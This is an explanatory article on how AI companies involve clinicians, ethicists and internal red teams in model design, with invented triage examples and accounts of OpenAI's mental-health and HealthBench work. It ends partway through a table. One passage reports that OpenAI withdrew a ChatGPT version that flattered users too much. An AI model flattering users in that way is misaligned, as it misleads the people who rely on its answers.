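# Interdisciplinary co-design teams and internal red teams with authority in AI companies: how they work and what they have changed

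## What co-design, review and red teaming mean inside an AI company

AI companies train and sell access to general-purpose models, which can write text and code, summarise research or operate a computer. Engineers and research scientists make most of the decisions involved. But a model that answers questions about medicine, wages or weapons raises problems they weren't trained to handle, so the companies also bring in clinicians, economists, policy specialists and people who are good at making systems fail.

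A company can ask experts to comment on finished work, or it can give them a share in decisions about what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Outsiders easily confuse the two arrangements because the company employs or credits experts in both. They differ in when the experts get involved and what happens if they object.

### Reviewers, co-designers and red teams

In an advisory review, reviewers assess work that other people designed, and the designers are free to accept or reject the findings. A co-designer helps decide a system's goals, data, tests and launch criteria, and shares responsibility for the result.

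*Interdisciplinary Teams*, a chapter in a textbook on building products with machine learning, describes an invented project that shows the difference between review and co-design. A short-video platform wants to predict from users' posts and viewing habits whether they are becoming depressed. It might then filter their feeds, show them information about depression or even tell their parents. A psychiatrist who reviews the finished feature can report that it raises too many false alarms. In co-design, the psychiatrist can ask before any model is trained whether the platform should make such predictions at all, how many false alarms are tolerable and whether parents should be told.

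An embedded expert is a specialist from outside engineering who works inside a development team for most of a project. Being on the team does not guarantee influence over its decisions, even for a technical specialist. In a real case from the same chapter, a team of eight, mostly software engineers, built a health product for a government client. Its only data scientist was formally a full member but felt isolated from the decisions. The data scientist was also absent from the team lead's talks with the client, and so could not push back early on requests that the data would never support.

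An internal red team is a group of staff whose job is to attack their own company's systems, plans or safety arguments to find failures first. The practice began in war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in the name to a Prussian tabletop game of 1812 that used red pieces for the enemy, while *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) links it to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in later American exercises. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, with teams that probed classified systems for weaknesses. AI developers widely adopted red teaming after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

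Red teaming became narrower when AI companies adopted it. The Defense Science Board (2003), in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, counted as a red team any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions, including devil's advocates. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies mostly attack models they have already built, whereas the older exercise questioned a project before anyone approved it. A team that is allowed to attack only the model will not find faults in the plan behind it. Security specialists, by contrast, overlook the AI components. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a literature review in which no paper described a conventional cyber red team exploiting one.

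### How a model gets built, and what becomes hard to undo

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring a released system. Before the first stage, a company decides how much computing power to buy, what to use it for, and which problem to solve. The stages overlap and repeat, but some choices are much harder to reverse than others, so it matters when an expert joins the work.

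The roadmap is the company's plan of what it will train, build and ship, with the computing power, staff and dates for each item. Companies commit much of the money for it long before there is a model to review. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing when it filed to go public in October 2026, as Herrera and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It owes much of that sum no matter how little computing its customers use. An amended filing in November put its purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due within a year, while the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. OpenAI committed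 about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its budget for the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

Some contracts are easier to end. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. Bills of this size still make it more expensive to hold a model back later, because many are due whether or not the company releases the model.

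The contracts set the total amount of computing but not how it is divided. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of research computing that goes to final training runs, which produce the models that companies release. The share was about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Still, an economist or clinician who first hears of a model when its final run is scheduled has probably missed most of the spending, and with it many of the choices about which ideas to pursue.

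Problem definition settles what a system is for, who will use it, what counts as success and what it must never do. While the definition exists only on paper, changing it takes almost no work. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams involved at this point to ask whether the problem needs AI at all. The definition gets harder to change as other people start to rely on it. If the depression project sets out to maximise accuracy, the data team collects data for accuracy, designers create screens that show only a prediction, and managers may judge the data scientists by their accuracy scores. If someone later asks for the system to explain each prediction, everyone's work has to change.

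The most expensive technical step to repeat is pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a vast body of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers filter the data beforehand and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. If they leave such examples in, the surest remedy is to train again. Post-training, the later rounds that shape how a model behaves, needs less computing power and more human labour. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. A clinician can therefore still change how a model talks to a suicidal user at this stage, but changing what it learned in pre-training is harder.

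Testing itself commits a company to little, since a team can always run another test, but the schedule around the tests becomes hard to change. Companies often set a launch gate, a point that a system may pass only if it meets stated conditions. Once customers expect the product on a given date, a company whose system fails a test must either delay the launch or relax the conditions. *Interdisciplinary Teams* reports that specialists in security, privacy, safety and fairness commonly complain that they want to shape a project early, but its team contacts them only at the end, when it needs their approval or help with a repair. A good result at the gate can also mislead, because systems tend to do better in tests before release than in real use.

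Safeguards differ in how easily a company can change them. Engineers can quickly adjust a filter outside the model that blocks harmful questions or answers, but changing a refusal that the model learned in training takes more work. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues write in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring so that one failure does less damage. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. Going back on a published rule hurts a company's reputation but requires no computing hardware.

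The company chooses who gets the model at release. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or let anyone download the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. It can later withdraw paid access, although this would anger customers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Monitoring gives a company another chance to fix problems it missed, usually without another round of pre-training, but users encounter those problems first. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, and found that subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after deployment.

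### Five steps of authority

A decision right is a written power to decide, block or get an answer on a stated kind of question. Job titles are a poor guide to who has one, so it is more useful to look at what a specialist can do when the rest of the team disagrees. The possibilities form a five-step scale.

1. Informed: the specialist learns of decisions and has no formal part in them. The psychiatrist on the depression project gets an email saying that the feature launches in March.
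2. Consulted: the team asks for an opinion and may ignore it. The Defense Science Board itself works on this footing. It gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice that commits the department to nothing.
3. Recommends and must receive a written answer: the team may still refuse, but it has to put its reasons on paper. The psychiatrist advises against telling parents, and the head of product must reply in writing before the launch. The board asked for something close to this for military red teams, namely a process in which leaders seriously consider a team's findings, and noted that considering them does not mean accepting them. A written answer lets other people check that the considering took place.
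4. Can stop work pending appeal: this is stop authority, the right to halt a release or a training run until somebody resolves the problem or a named superior overrules the objection. A rule that a security expert must sign off on a system's architecture has this effect, provided that someone higher up can hear an appeal.
5. Owns part of the plan: the specialist controls a budget, a share of the computing power or the launch criteria. The psychiatrist sets the highest rate of false alarms at which the feature may go out. A partial example from real life is the US Navy's programme for finding weaknesses in its own missile submarines, which began in the early 1970s. It had stable funding and answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections, though it did not control the submarines' budget.

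Each right applies to a particular kind of question, so one person can have different levels of authority on different questions. The psychiatrist might set the limit on false alarms but have no say in the computing budget. Advisory reviewers usually have only the right to be consulted, or at most the right to demand an answer. People are co-designers only if they decide some of the criteria. A red team can have any level of authority on the scale.

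More authority does not always give a better result. The Defense Science Board warned that a red team that intervenes too early and too forcefully can lead an organisation to dismiss promising ideas. The authority to stop work also differs in kind from owning part of the plan, because a person with a computing budget can start work that nobody else would have started, while a person who can only stop work has to react to what others propose. The right to stop a release applies after the company has spent most of the money.

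Powers granted in writing can also go unused, and a veto that staff are afraid to use is less useful than advice that managers take seriously. Ren and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe companies that adopt safety policies without the practices to match, and workplaces where employees take a personal risk by raising ethical concerns.

### Influence, and why it is hard to observe

A team's influence is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without that team. Suppose a company delays a model by four weeks after its red team objects, but would have needed three of those weeks anyway to finish the billing system. The team's influence on the date was one week. Anyone can see the four-week delay, but even people inside the company can only guess how much of it would have happened without the red team.

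Companies publish few of their internal disagreements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how companies develop, test and safeguard most advanced models, and least about the models they use only internally. Companies withhold some of this information to protect trade secrets. Ren and colleagues note that fear for the company's reputation is another strong reason to keep red-team results private. The cases that become public are probably unrepresentative, because companies have reason to publicise problems they fixed and departing employees have reason to talk about problems that management ignored.

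Successes leave even less evidence, because the work of lawyers and fairness specialists shows mainly as an absence of problems. This makes it hard to credit in a performance review and even harder to assess from outside the company. A powerful team may also have few proposals to reject, because engineers who expect a refusal drop the idea before they write it down. A lack of recorded vetoes therefore doesn't show whether a company's red team is weak or powerful.

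Research has made little progress in overcoming these obstacles. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of company work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average. Only two ran controlled experiments, the method best suited to separating a team's effect from other influences. Although interviews are good evidence of how the people involved saw a decision, they are weak evidence of what the company would have done without the team. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included any from Asia, even though several major developers are Chinese.

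Four questions help in judging a case from this kind of evidence. The first is who found the problem, since a journalist, a customer or an external evaluator (an outside organisation that tests the company's models) may have found it before the internal team did. The second is who made the decision, which shows where the team stood on the scale in that case, whatever its charter said. The third is what changed. A cancelled training run, a stricter launch criterion or a new filter counts for more than a new committee. The fourth is what else could explain the change, since laws, lawsuits, bad press, rivals' launches and chip shortages also cause companies to change, often in the same month.

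Suppose the head of product at the video platform drops the plan to message parents. The psychiatrist had found the problem and objected in March, the lawyers raised privacy law in April, and a rival's similar feature drew press coverage in May. We can't tell how much the psychiatrist's objection influenced the decision unless a dated memo shows that the head of product made it before the lawyers wrote.

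## How domain experts join the design of an AI system

Co-design is mostly the ordinary work of finding the right experts, agreeing with them on what the system is for, writing the plan down, building tests, settling arguments and checking what happens after release. An invented project shows how these steps depend on one another. A group of clinics receives 10,000 messages a week from patients and wants an assistant that sorts them by urgency. Nurses will read the urgent messages within the hour and the rest by the next working day. About 4% of the messages describe an emergency, defined as anything a nurse should see within the hour. Some emergencies are easy to overlook, such as a request for a repeat prescription that mentions chest pain in its last line. The company building the assistant plans to launch it in week 24.

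### Finding the right people and agreeing on the problem

This problem calls for a triage nurse, who knows how patients describe emergencies, and an emergency physician, who sees what happens to those who wait. Some patients and the receptionists who sort the messages now would be useful too. *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* describes a similar mix in a project on intensive care. Each of the project's two workshops had 15 to 17 people, including at least one physician, nurse, healthcare expert, data scientist and specialist in how people use computers. The clinicians knew what would matter on the ward, and the data scientists knew what they could probably build. A kit of AI capabilities with real examples helped everyone else suggest ideas.

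*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the people who will live with a system share in decisions at every phase, from framing the problem to maintenance. The proposal draws on a literature review and four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, practitioners and advocates. According to the paper, most existing projects consult outsiders in a single phase and let experts define the problem. Money is part of the reason. One participant said that monthly meetings would last only if the budget paid for community members' childcare and travel.

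The group then has to agree on the target variable, the quantity the model learns to predict. For the message sorter, the engineers suggest using the clinics' own records and counting every message that staff answered within an hour as urgent. The records are free and there are millions of them. But the nurse knows that staff answer prescription requests quickly because they are easy, while a long message about chest pain that arrives at six in the evening waits until morning. A model trained on these records would learn which messages are quick to answer rather than which are urgent, and the engineers could not have discovered this from the data alone.

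A nurse on a design team has to speak up in a room of engineers who run the project and may earn more. The workshop format in *Making the Right Thing* (2025) could help. Participants individually rated three ideas for AI products for 15 minutes, then spent 10 minutes as a group placing the ideas on a chart of risks and benefits. Rating the ideas in writing first would let a nurse record an opinion before hearing the lead engineer's.

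Shared words can also hide disagreement. A nurse uses "urgent" to mean the patient may get worse, while a product manager may take it to mean the customer expects a fast reply. "Sensitivity" is the share of true cases that a clinical test catches. Engineers usually call this "recall" and may think a "sensitive" model is one whose output changes with small changes in its input.

A European method called interdisciplinary-by-design tries to deal with such gaps before design begins. It has four phases. Each discipline sets out which solutions it could accept, and the group looks for the overlap. The members then agree on a vocabulary, build scenarios of how people might use the system, and assess the result together. If E, M and L are the sets of designs acceptable to the engineers, the medical staff and the lawyers, the group may choose only from

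E ∩ M ∩ L,

the designs that belong to all three. E might contain any system that sorts messages accurately enough. M leaves out those that could let a stroke wait overnight, and L those that send patient records to an unapproved supplier. If nothing remains, the company has learned in a few meetings that it should drop the project.

In social robotics, philosophers and sociologists worried for years that robots would deceive people into thinking they were not machines, which the robots of the time could not do. The debate turned only later to the likelier problem of people deceiving themselves. This history suggests that a team can lose more time by skipping definitions than by working them out at the start. The method is still a proposal, however, and an impatient team may resent spending its first weeks on definitions.

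### What a clinician can change in week 1 and in week 20

Suppose the company trains the sorter on reply speed without consulting anyone, then asks the emergency physician to review it in week 20. The physician reads 1,000 messages, finds 40 emergencies and compares them with the model's choices. The first row of the table gives the result. All its figures are invented.

| Version of the sorter | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Total marked urgent |
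|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reply speed, as built | 24 | 16 | 80 | 104 |
| Same model, threshold lowered in week 20 | 32 | 8 | 280 | 312 |
| Designed with the physician from week 1 | 37 | 3 | 130 | 167 |

The model gives each message a score and marks it urgent if the score passes a threshold. With four weeks to go, the physician can ask for a lower threshold, which halves the missed emergencies but more than triples the false alarms. Nurses who open 312 urgent messages to find 32 emergencies may soon stop hurrying. The physician can also add a warning that tells patients with chest pain to call an ambulance, which is worth doing but doesn't change how the model sorts messages.

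A physician who joins a project in its first week can change what the model is trained to predict. Two clinicians label old messages by how soon a nurse should have seen each one, and a third settles their disagreements, so that the model learns from medical judgements.

The physician can also say how bad each kind of mistake is. If the team counts all mistakes equally, the sorter as built looks best, with 96 errors against 133 for the co-designed version. An engineer told to maximise accuracy would have good reason to keep it. Now let a missed emergency cost as much as C false alarms, so that the total cost is

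C × missed emergencies + false alarms.

At C = 50, the weighted error total is 880 for the sorter as built, 680 for the version with the lower threshold and 280 for the co-designed version. The co-designed version has a lower total than the original when C exceeds 50/13, or about 4. An engineer who never asks clinicians has in effect set C at 1, but few clinicians would put it even as low as 4.

The loss from missing an emergency, C, measured relative to the loss from a false alarm, also determines the threshold for marking a message urgent. If a message has probability p of being an emergency, leaving it in the routine pile has an expected loss of p × C, and marking it urgent has an expected loss of 1 − p. The model should therefore mark it urgent whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + C), which is about 2% when C is 50. This rule works only if the model's score is the probability of an emergency.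 In the model trained on reply speed, the score is the probability of a quick answer, so in week 20 the physician can only try different thresholds and count the errors.

The physician in week 20 is limited mainly by the schedule. The company could postpone the launch, label new data and retrain the sorter. If the sorter is a general-purpose language model working from written instructions, the physician could rewrite the definition of urgency in an afternoon, so a late reviewer has more room to make changes than the table suggests. But the team would still need newly labelled messages to test the new version, and the clinics may already have planned their nurses' shifts around the old one.

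### Why a clean handover fails

The physician would save a lot of time by writing down the requirements in week 1, handing them to the engineers and returning for the launch. Software teams often divide work this way. They agree on how their components will connect, and then each team works alone, using a simplified description of the other components called an abstraction. Programmers call an abstraction leaky when the details it hides turn out to matter to the people who rely on it.

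The design of an AI component is hard to separate from the design of the rest of the system. *Interdisciplinary Teams* explains that data scientists find out what is possible by trying it, so they keep changing what their component needs and what it delivers. They also lack good ways to describe what a model can and can't do. Safety and fairness depend on how the whole system behaves in use, and each team may assume that another is responsible for them. The message sorter could be accurate and still fail because the nurses' screen shows only the first two lines of each message. The physician's requirements from week 1 would not have covered this, because the screen didn't exist yet.

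The chapter also describes a real team of four data scientists who built a quality-control model for an outside client. The client gave them the data and the task, and they had no control over either. They struggled to reach the client's experts, who could have explained the data. Nobody had set requirements for fairness, robustness or explanations, so the data scientists did not feel responsible for testing them, and the contract did not assign that work to anyone.

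*‘It Is Not Always Discovery Time’* (Windl, Feger and colleagues, 2022) identifies four approaches to this problem among interaction designers who work with AI: a priori, post-hoc, model-centric and competence-centric.

Shared documents can help if people with and without technical training can use them. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of eight practitioners in the United States: four AI developers, two product managers and two interface designers. Most agreed that someone with technical expertise should draft the plan. One said, "My PM often overestimates what the model can achieve." But five described a breakdown when the draft reached colleagues without technical training, and two said these colleagues depended on the engineers to interpret it.

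Wu and colleagues then built a web tool, also called AI LEGO, that divides a plan into blocks, one for each stage from formulating the problem to collecting feedback. In each block, the developer answers a question about a choice, such as where the training data comes from. A non-technical colleague opens the same block and gets a matching question, such as how the training might go wrong or whether the measures of success are sufficient. In the full version, this colleague can also invent people the system would affect, and a language model simulates their concerns. For the message sorter, the developer would have had to write "messages answered within an hour" in the data block, where the nurse could have objected to it.

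Eighteen other practitioners tried AI LEGO in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developers drafted plans for systems based on real AI incidents, with the names removed. The managers and designers then spent about 15 minutes on each plan looking for harmful design choices, using either AI LEGO or a Google document with an established table for listing harms. With AI LEGO, they found 195% more harmful choices on average. The harms they found were also rated more likely to occur, with a median rating 1.25 points higher on a four-point scale.

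Two of the researchers rated the harms, though they did not know which tool had produced each one. A bigger limitation for co-design is that the team members were strangers who worked in separate sessions, and none of them had to persuade the developer to change the plan. The results are good evidence that a structured document helps people notice problems, but little evidence about whether a developer would act on a nurse's objection when the launch date is at stake.

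Prototypes reveal problems that written plans miss. In a design sprint, a method from Google Ventures, a mixed team spends five days mapping a problem, sketching solutions, choosing one, building a rough version and testing it. *Toward a human‐centric co‐design methodology for AI detection of differences* applies the method to a radiotherapy system that detects when the delivered dose differs from the planned one. In these sprints, the team learns which safety features the staff need and how sensitive the alerts should be, while both are still easy to change. For the message sorter, a paper mock-up of the nurses' inbox would be enough to expose the two-line problem.

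### Tests, launch criteria and arguments

Experts can write test cases that engineers would not think of. For the sorter, the nurse might contribute an elderly man who plays down his symptoms, a mother writing in her second language, and a patient who sends a worried message every day and is right to worry this time. Each case includes the correct answer and the reason for it.

Turning professional judgement into a score is harder. Charlotte Li and colleagues report in ACM's *Proceedings of the 2026 Designing Interactive Systems Conference* on a workshop in which 23 journalism professionals helped design tests of AI for their field. The difficulties included making a specific task measurable, choosing measures that matched journalistic values, and balancing the needs of different groups. The result was a "cookbook" for building evaluations, which journalists can adapt to their own work.

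Suppose the physician and the engineers agree that the sorter may launch if it catches at least 90% of emergencies with no more than 150 false alarms per 1,000 messages. The co-designed version passes, catching 37 of 40 emergencies. But with so few emergencies in the test, the true share it misses could be from about 2% to 20%. The physician asks for a test with 400 emergencies, which would narrow the range to a few percentage points on either side of the result. Because emergencies make up 4% of messages, the team would need to label about 10,000 messages. At 30 seconds each, this would take one person 83 hours.

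Few hospitals can spare an emergency physician for two weeks to read old messages, so the team can have nurses label the clear cases and send the physician only the doubtful ones. The team can also find many emergencies quickly by looking up patients who went to hospital soon after writing to a clinic, although it still needs an ordinary sample of messages to count the false alarms. Whoever designed the sorter, a company that can't find this much expert time doesn't know whether it is safe.

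The tests will not settle every disagreement. The sorter would mark about 1,670 messages a week as urgent, but the head of operations has enough nurses for only 1,200. Raising the threshold would solve the staffing problem, but the physician refuses because the sorter would miss more emergencies. Both positions are reasonable, so the team should agree in advance on who has the authority to decide.

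According to *Visualization Design Sprints for Online and On-Campus Courses* (2021), a design sprint usually gives the final say to a "decider", such as the chief executive. This is quick, but the experts only advise. Mushkani and colleagues would instead give the affected communities a veto. A company might prefer a middle course in which the clinics' chief medical officer rules on patient safety disputes within a week and gives written reasons. In this case, the officer keeps the physician's criterion and launches the sorter in half the clinics, where it marks about 835 messages a week as urgent.

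After release, the emergencies that matter most are hard to find because the sorter has marked them routine. Of every 1,000 messages, it marks 833 routine, and only 3 of those are emergencies. A nurse who rereads 200 routine messages at random will find fewer than one on average. The team therefore also traces every patient who went to hospital within two days of sending a message marked routine. The physician has to judge these cases, since an engineer can't tell whether an earlier reply would have made a difference.

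Follow-up can also show that a safeguard does harm. For a paper in the same ACM volume, Mengqi Shi and colleagues interviewed 18 older adults who use conversational AI for emotional support. When safety features redirected the conversation, participants felt interrupted or no longer in control, and this sometimes added to their distress. A clinician who approved such a feature before launch would have been unlikely to predict this.

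### Where to place the experts

The company could put the physician on a team with the engineers, under the same manager, for as long as the product exists. The physician then hears about small decisions as people make them, including those nobody thought were medical. But the team can't include every useful specialist, because the number of pairs who may need to talk grows faster than the team does. A team of 7 has 21 pairs, and a team of 14 has 91. Membership alone also guarantees little, as the isolated data scientist on the government health project found.

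An embedded expert on loan joins for one project and keeps a job elsewhere, perhaps at a hospital or university. The expert can risk being unpopular with the team because they have another employer. But when the loan ends, the team loses the person who knows why it chose its labels.

Large companies can instead keep a central team of specialists and lend them to product teams. This suits economists and policy staff as well as clinicians. The specialists have colleagues who understand their work and a manager who doesn't depend on the launch, but each may have four projects at once. If they come only when a product team calls, they will miss the problems that the team doesn't notice. For example, the engineers who chose reply speed as a target didn't see that it raised a medical question.

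Workshops at fixed points take the least of the experts' time. The session in *Making the Right Thing* took about an hour and a half including interviews, and a sprint takes a week. But the engineers keep making decisions between workshops, and some of these may already be hard to undo by the next one. For the message sorter, workshops could produce a good definition of urgency but probably not 10,000 consistent labels. Lending experts to the team nearly full-time for the first weeks, then for a regular half-day, and for more time again during testing would fit the work better.

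### Embedded ethics and the price of sharing ownership

In *An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (2020), McLennan, Fiske and colleagues proposed placing ethicists inside development teams. By 2022 there was detailed guidance on applying the approach to medical AI. Ideally, the ethicist is a dedicated member of the team from planning to release. If the team can't afford a dedicated ethicist, one based elsewhere should join its meetings regularly. The team agrees at the start how often they will meet and who will attend, and later reviews whether the arrangement works. The ethicist needs a basic grasp of machine learning and the clinical field, and must state which ethical position an argument rests on and why it suits the project. Jeantine Lunshof has worked as an embedded ethicist for years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a centre for biological engineering, where she attends laboratory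 meetings, co-writes papers and helps draft research protocols.

The approach's proponents don't want ethicists to control development, because they think developers will speak more openly to a colleague than to a regulator. Responsibility may stay with the lead developer, as it stays with the treating doctor when a hospital ethicist gives advice, or the team may share it more evenly. If it stays with the lead developer, the ethicist only advises, even if they attend many meetings. The proponents warn that where investors have put in a lot of money, the people in charge may make vital decisions without properly considering the ethics. They ask teams to set out in advance who decides and how they will handle disagreements, but this helps only if the procedure binds the lead developer too.

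Engineers often outrank domain experts because engineers' contributions are easier to measure. Designers who propose AI features have trouble showing that the features would pay for themselves, and a physician whose advice prevents a death can't use sales figures to show the value of that advice. A written launch criterion partly corrects this imbalance, because the engineers need the physician's agreement to meet it.

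But the physician becomes less independent with each decision. Someone who chose the labels, wrote the tests and agreed to the launch criteria has reason to hope that the sorter passes. By week 20 the engineers are also friends, and delaying them is unpleasant. Even an honest physician has blind spots, and these will now appear in both the training labels and the tests. If the physician thinks of emergencies only as physical, the model will learn to treat messages about suicide as routine, and the tests will score this as correct.

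The company may also use the expert's name to reassure customers, a practice that critics call ethics washing. Confidentiality rules can then prevent the expert from correcting the impression this gives. Proponents of embedded ethics respond that the ethicist's task is separate from making a product acceptable or marketable, and that ethicists should not assume technology is the best answer to a problem. They also want teams to publish the issues they found, their reasoning, and their unresolved disagreements, as far as confidentiality allows. A company that could lose sales from such a report may cite confidentiality to withhold much of it.

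The table of errors offers a better argument for close involvement. The independent reviewer in week 20 could say anything but could change only a threshold. The company also doesn't have to give both jobs to one person. It can keep the physician on the team and ask a second clinician, who had no part in the labels and reports to someone else, to write some of the tests. In the example of the invented clinics, one of the second clinician's tests is a message from a patient asking how many of her tablets would be dangerous to take, which the sorter files under prescriptions.

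## What expert co-design has measurably changed

### What 161 studies of industry practice can show

The widest review of real practice, by Deng and colleagues in August 2026, covers 161 studies dating from 2019 to 2025. The studies rely mostly on interviews, and only two are controlled experiments. Surveys appear in 28 and workshops in 26, and researchers observed people at work in three.

The review finds progress in fairness work. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness. Those who did test usually started after a public incident or because one colleague cared, and some discovered biases "by happenstance". Studies since 2023 describe regular testing procedures, and several from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that look for bias while still defining the problem. Companies have also created specialised jobs, such as responsible AI engineer, AI ethics specialist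 and policy analyst.

The main obstacle has hardly changed. More than 120 of the papers, old and new, report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and shipping products. Responsible AI teams are understaffed and have to fit their tests into product teams' deadlines. The low priority also limits work with outside experts. In two of the studies, attempts to involve them in evaluating models failed because the schedules didn't match and the budget was too small, although the internal teams wanted the help. Privacy rules also often prevent developers of medical systems from showing clinicians the data.

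An obstacle that people in many companies describe over six years is probably common, but the number of papers describing it doesn't measure how much it matters. The apparent rise in fairness testing is less certain because it comes from comparing different people in different companies. Vaast avoided that problem by returning in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020. They thought the field took ethics more seriously than before, but their views don't show whether products changed. Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may differ.

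An earlier study led by Deng, *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), used interviews and workshops to examine how people in different jobs work together on fairness. It found two habits. Some practitioners did "bridging" work, helping colleagues from different disciplines overcome the barriers between them, and got little recognition for it. Others "piggybacked" on initiatives the company already supported. For example, a designer might get a fairness test approved by adding it to a privacy review. Both habits help get the work done, but they also hide who was responsible for it, as the company's records would credit the designer's test to the privacy programme.

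Health is a better place to look for effects, because clinicians can rate a reply or count the errors in a patient's record.

### ChatGPT's replies to people in distress

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while it was still working on better tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). In early September it announced a 120-day plan in which more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise on mental health and help evaluate its models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3.

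OpenAI published the results on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. By then, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had contributed by writing ideal replies to difficult messages, analysing and rating the replies of different models, and advising on the general approach.

In OpenAI's five-step process for this work, staff define the problem, begin to measure it, ask outside experts to check the definitions and policies, retrain the model and adjust the product, and then measure again. The experts formally enter at the third step, after OpenAI has chosen which harms to work on. The clinicians who wrote ideal replies contributed more directly than reviewers of finished work would, but OpenAI describes no decision that they could block, so on the scale of authority they were consulted. Some of the advice may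 predate GPT-5, since a later OpenAI post mentions more than two years of collaboration with mental health and safety experts.

OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | Fall in unsatisfactory replies as rated by clinicians | Share of replies passing an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% |
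| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% |

These columns use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so their figures include any difference between GPT-4o and the first version of GPT-5. The other two columns compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5, which is a fairer test of the update. However, the standard in those columns is OpenAI's own guide to good and bad replies, which it also used to train the model, so the model should do better.

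In the psychosis category, the share of replies that failed the automated test dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while the clinicians found a reduction of 39%. Different starting points could explain part of that gap. The clinicians' ratings are still the better guide to how a professional would judge the replies, even though OpenAI recruited the raters and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

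These figures don't measure what happened to users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. Better replies may help some of them, but a reply that satisfies a clinician can still upset the person who reads it, much as safety features made some older adults feel interrupted.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement the clinicians caused. Within a few months, OpenAI retrained the model, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It also had other reasons to act. In April 2025 it had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered users too much, and it has acknowledged that lawsuits over mental health have since become numerous enough for a California court to coordinate them in one proceeding. To isolate the clinicians' contribution,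 OpenAI would have had to train a second copy of the August model on replies written by its own staff, and its account includes no such comparison.

### HealthBench and the value of physicians' criteria

Physicians had more say in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, although the question they worked on was narrower. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for scoring the replies, typically about 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For a message about crushing chest pain, one criterion might add points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and another subtract points for suggesting a night's rest. A language model, GPT-4.1, scores the replies.

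The physicians joined while OpenAI was designing the test and decided what counts as a good answer. This role gave them no say in what OpenAI trained or when it released a model. But engineers work to improve the scores they can see, so the people who write a test may still influence later models.

Scores have risen quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for the later model o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5's reasoning version, according to OpenAI. On the hardest conversations, the same models scored 0.0%, 31.6% and 46.2%. Reliability was a weaker point for the models first tested. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that their worst-case performance was a third lower. These models differ in so many ways that the scores can't show what the physicians' criteria contributed. Engineers may have used the criteria to find and fix faults, or better general training alone may have raised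 the scores.

On this test, physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but not answers from April 2025 models, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. If that holds elsewhere, companies will gain more from asking experts what a good answer should achieve than from asking them to correct individual answers.

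Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, came closer to isolating the physicians' contribution. They trained several copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. For each conversation, each copy wrote 16 answers, another model scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. The copies compared below differed only in the information the scoring model received. The researchers then tested the copies on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

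| What the scoring model had to go on | Result on HealthBench |
|---|---|
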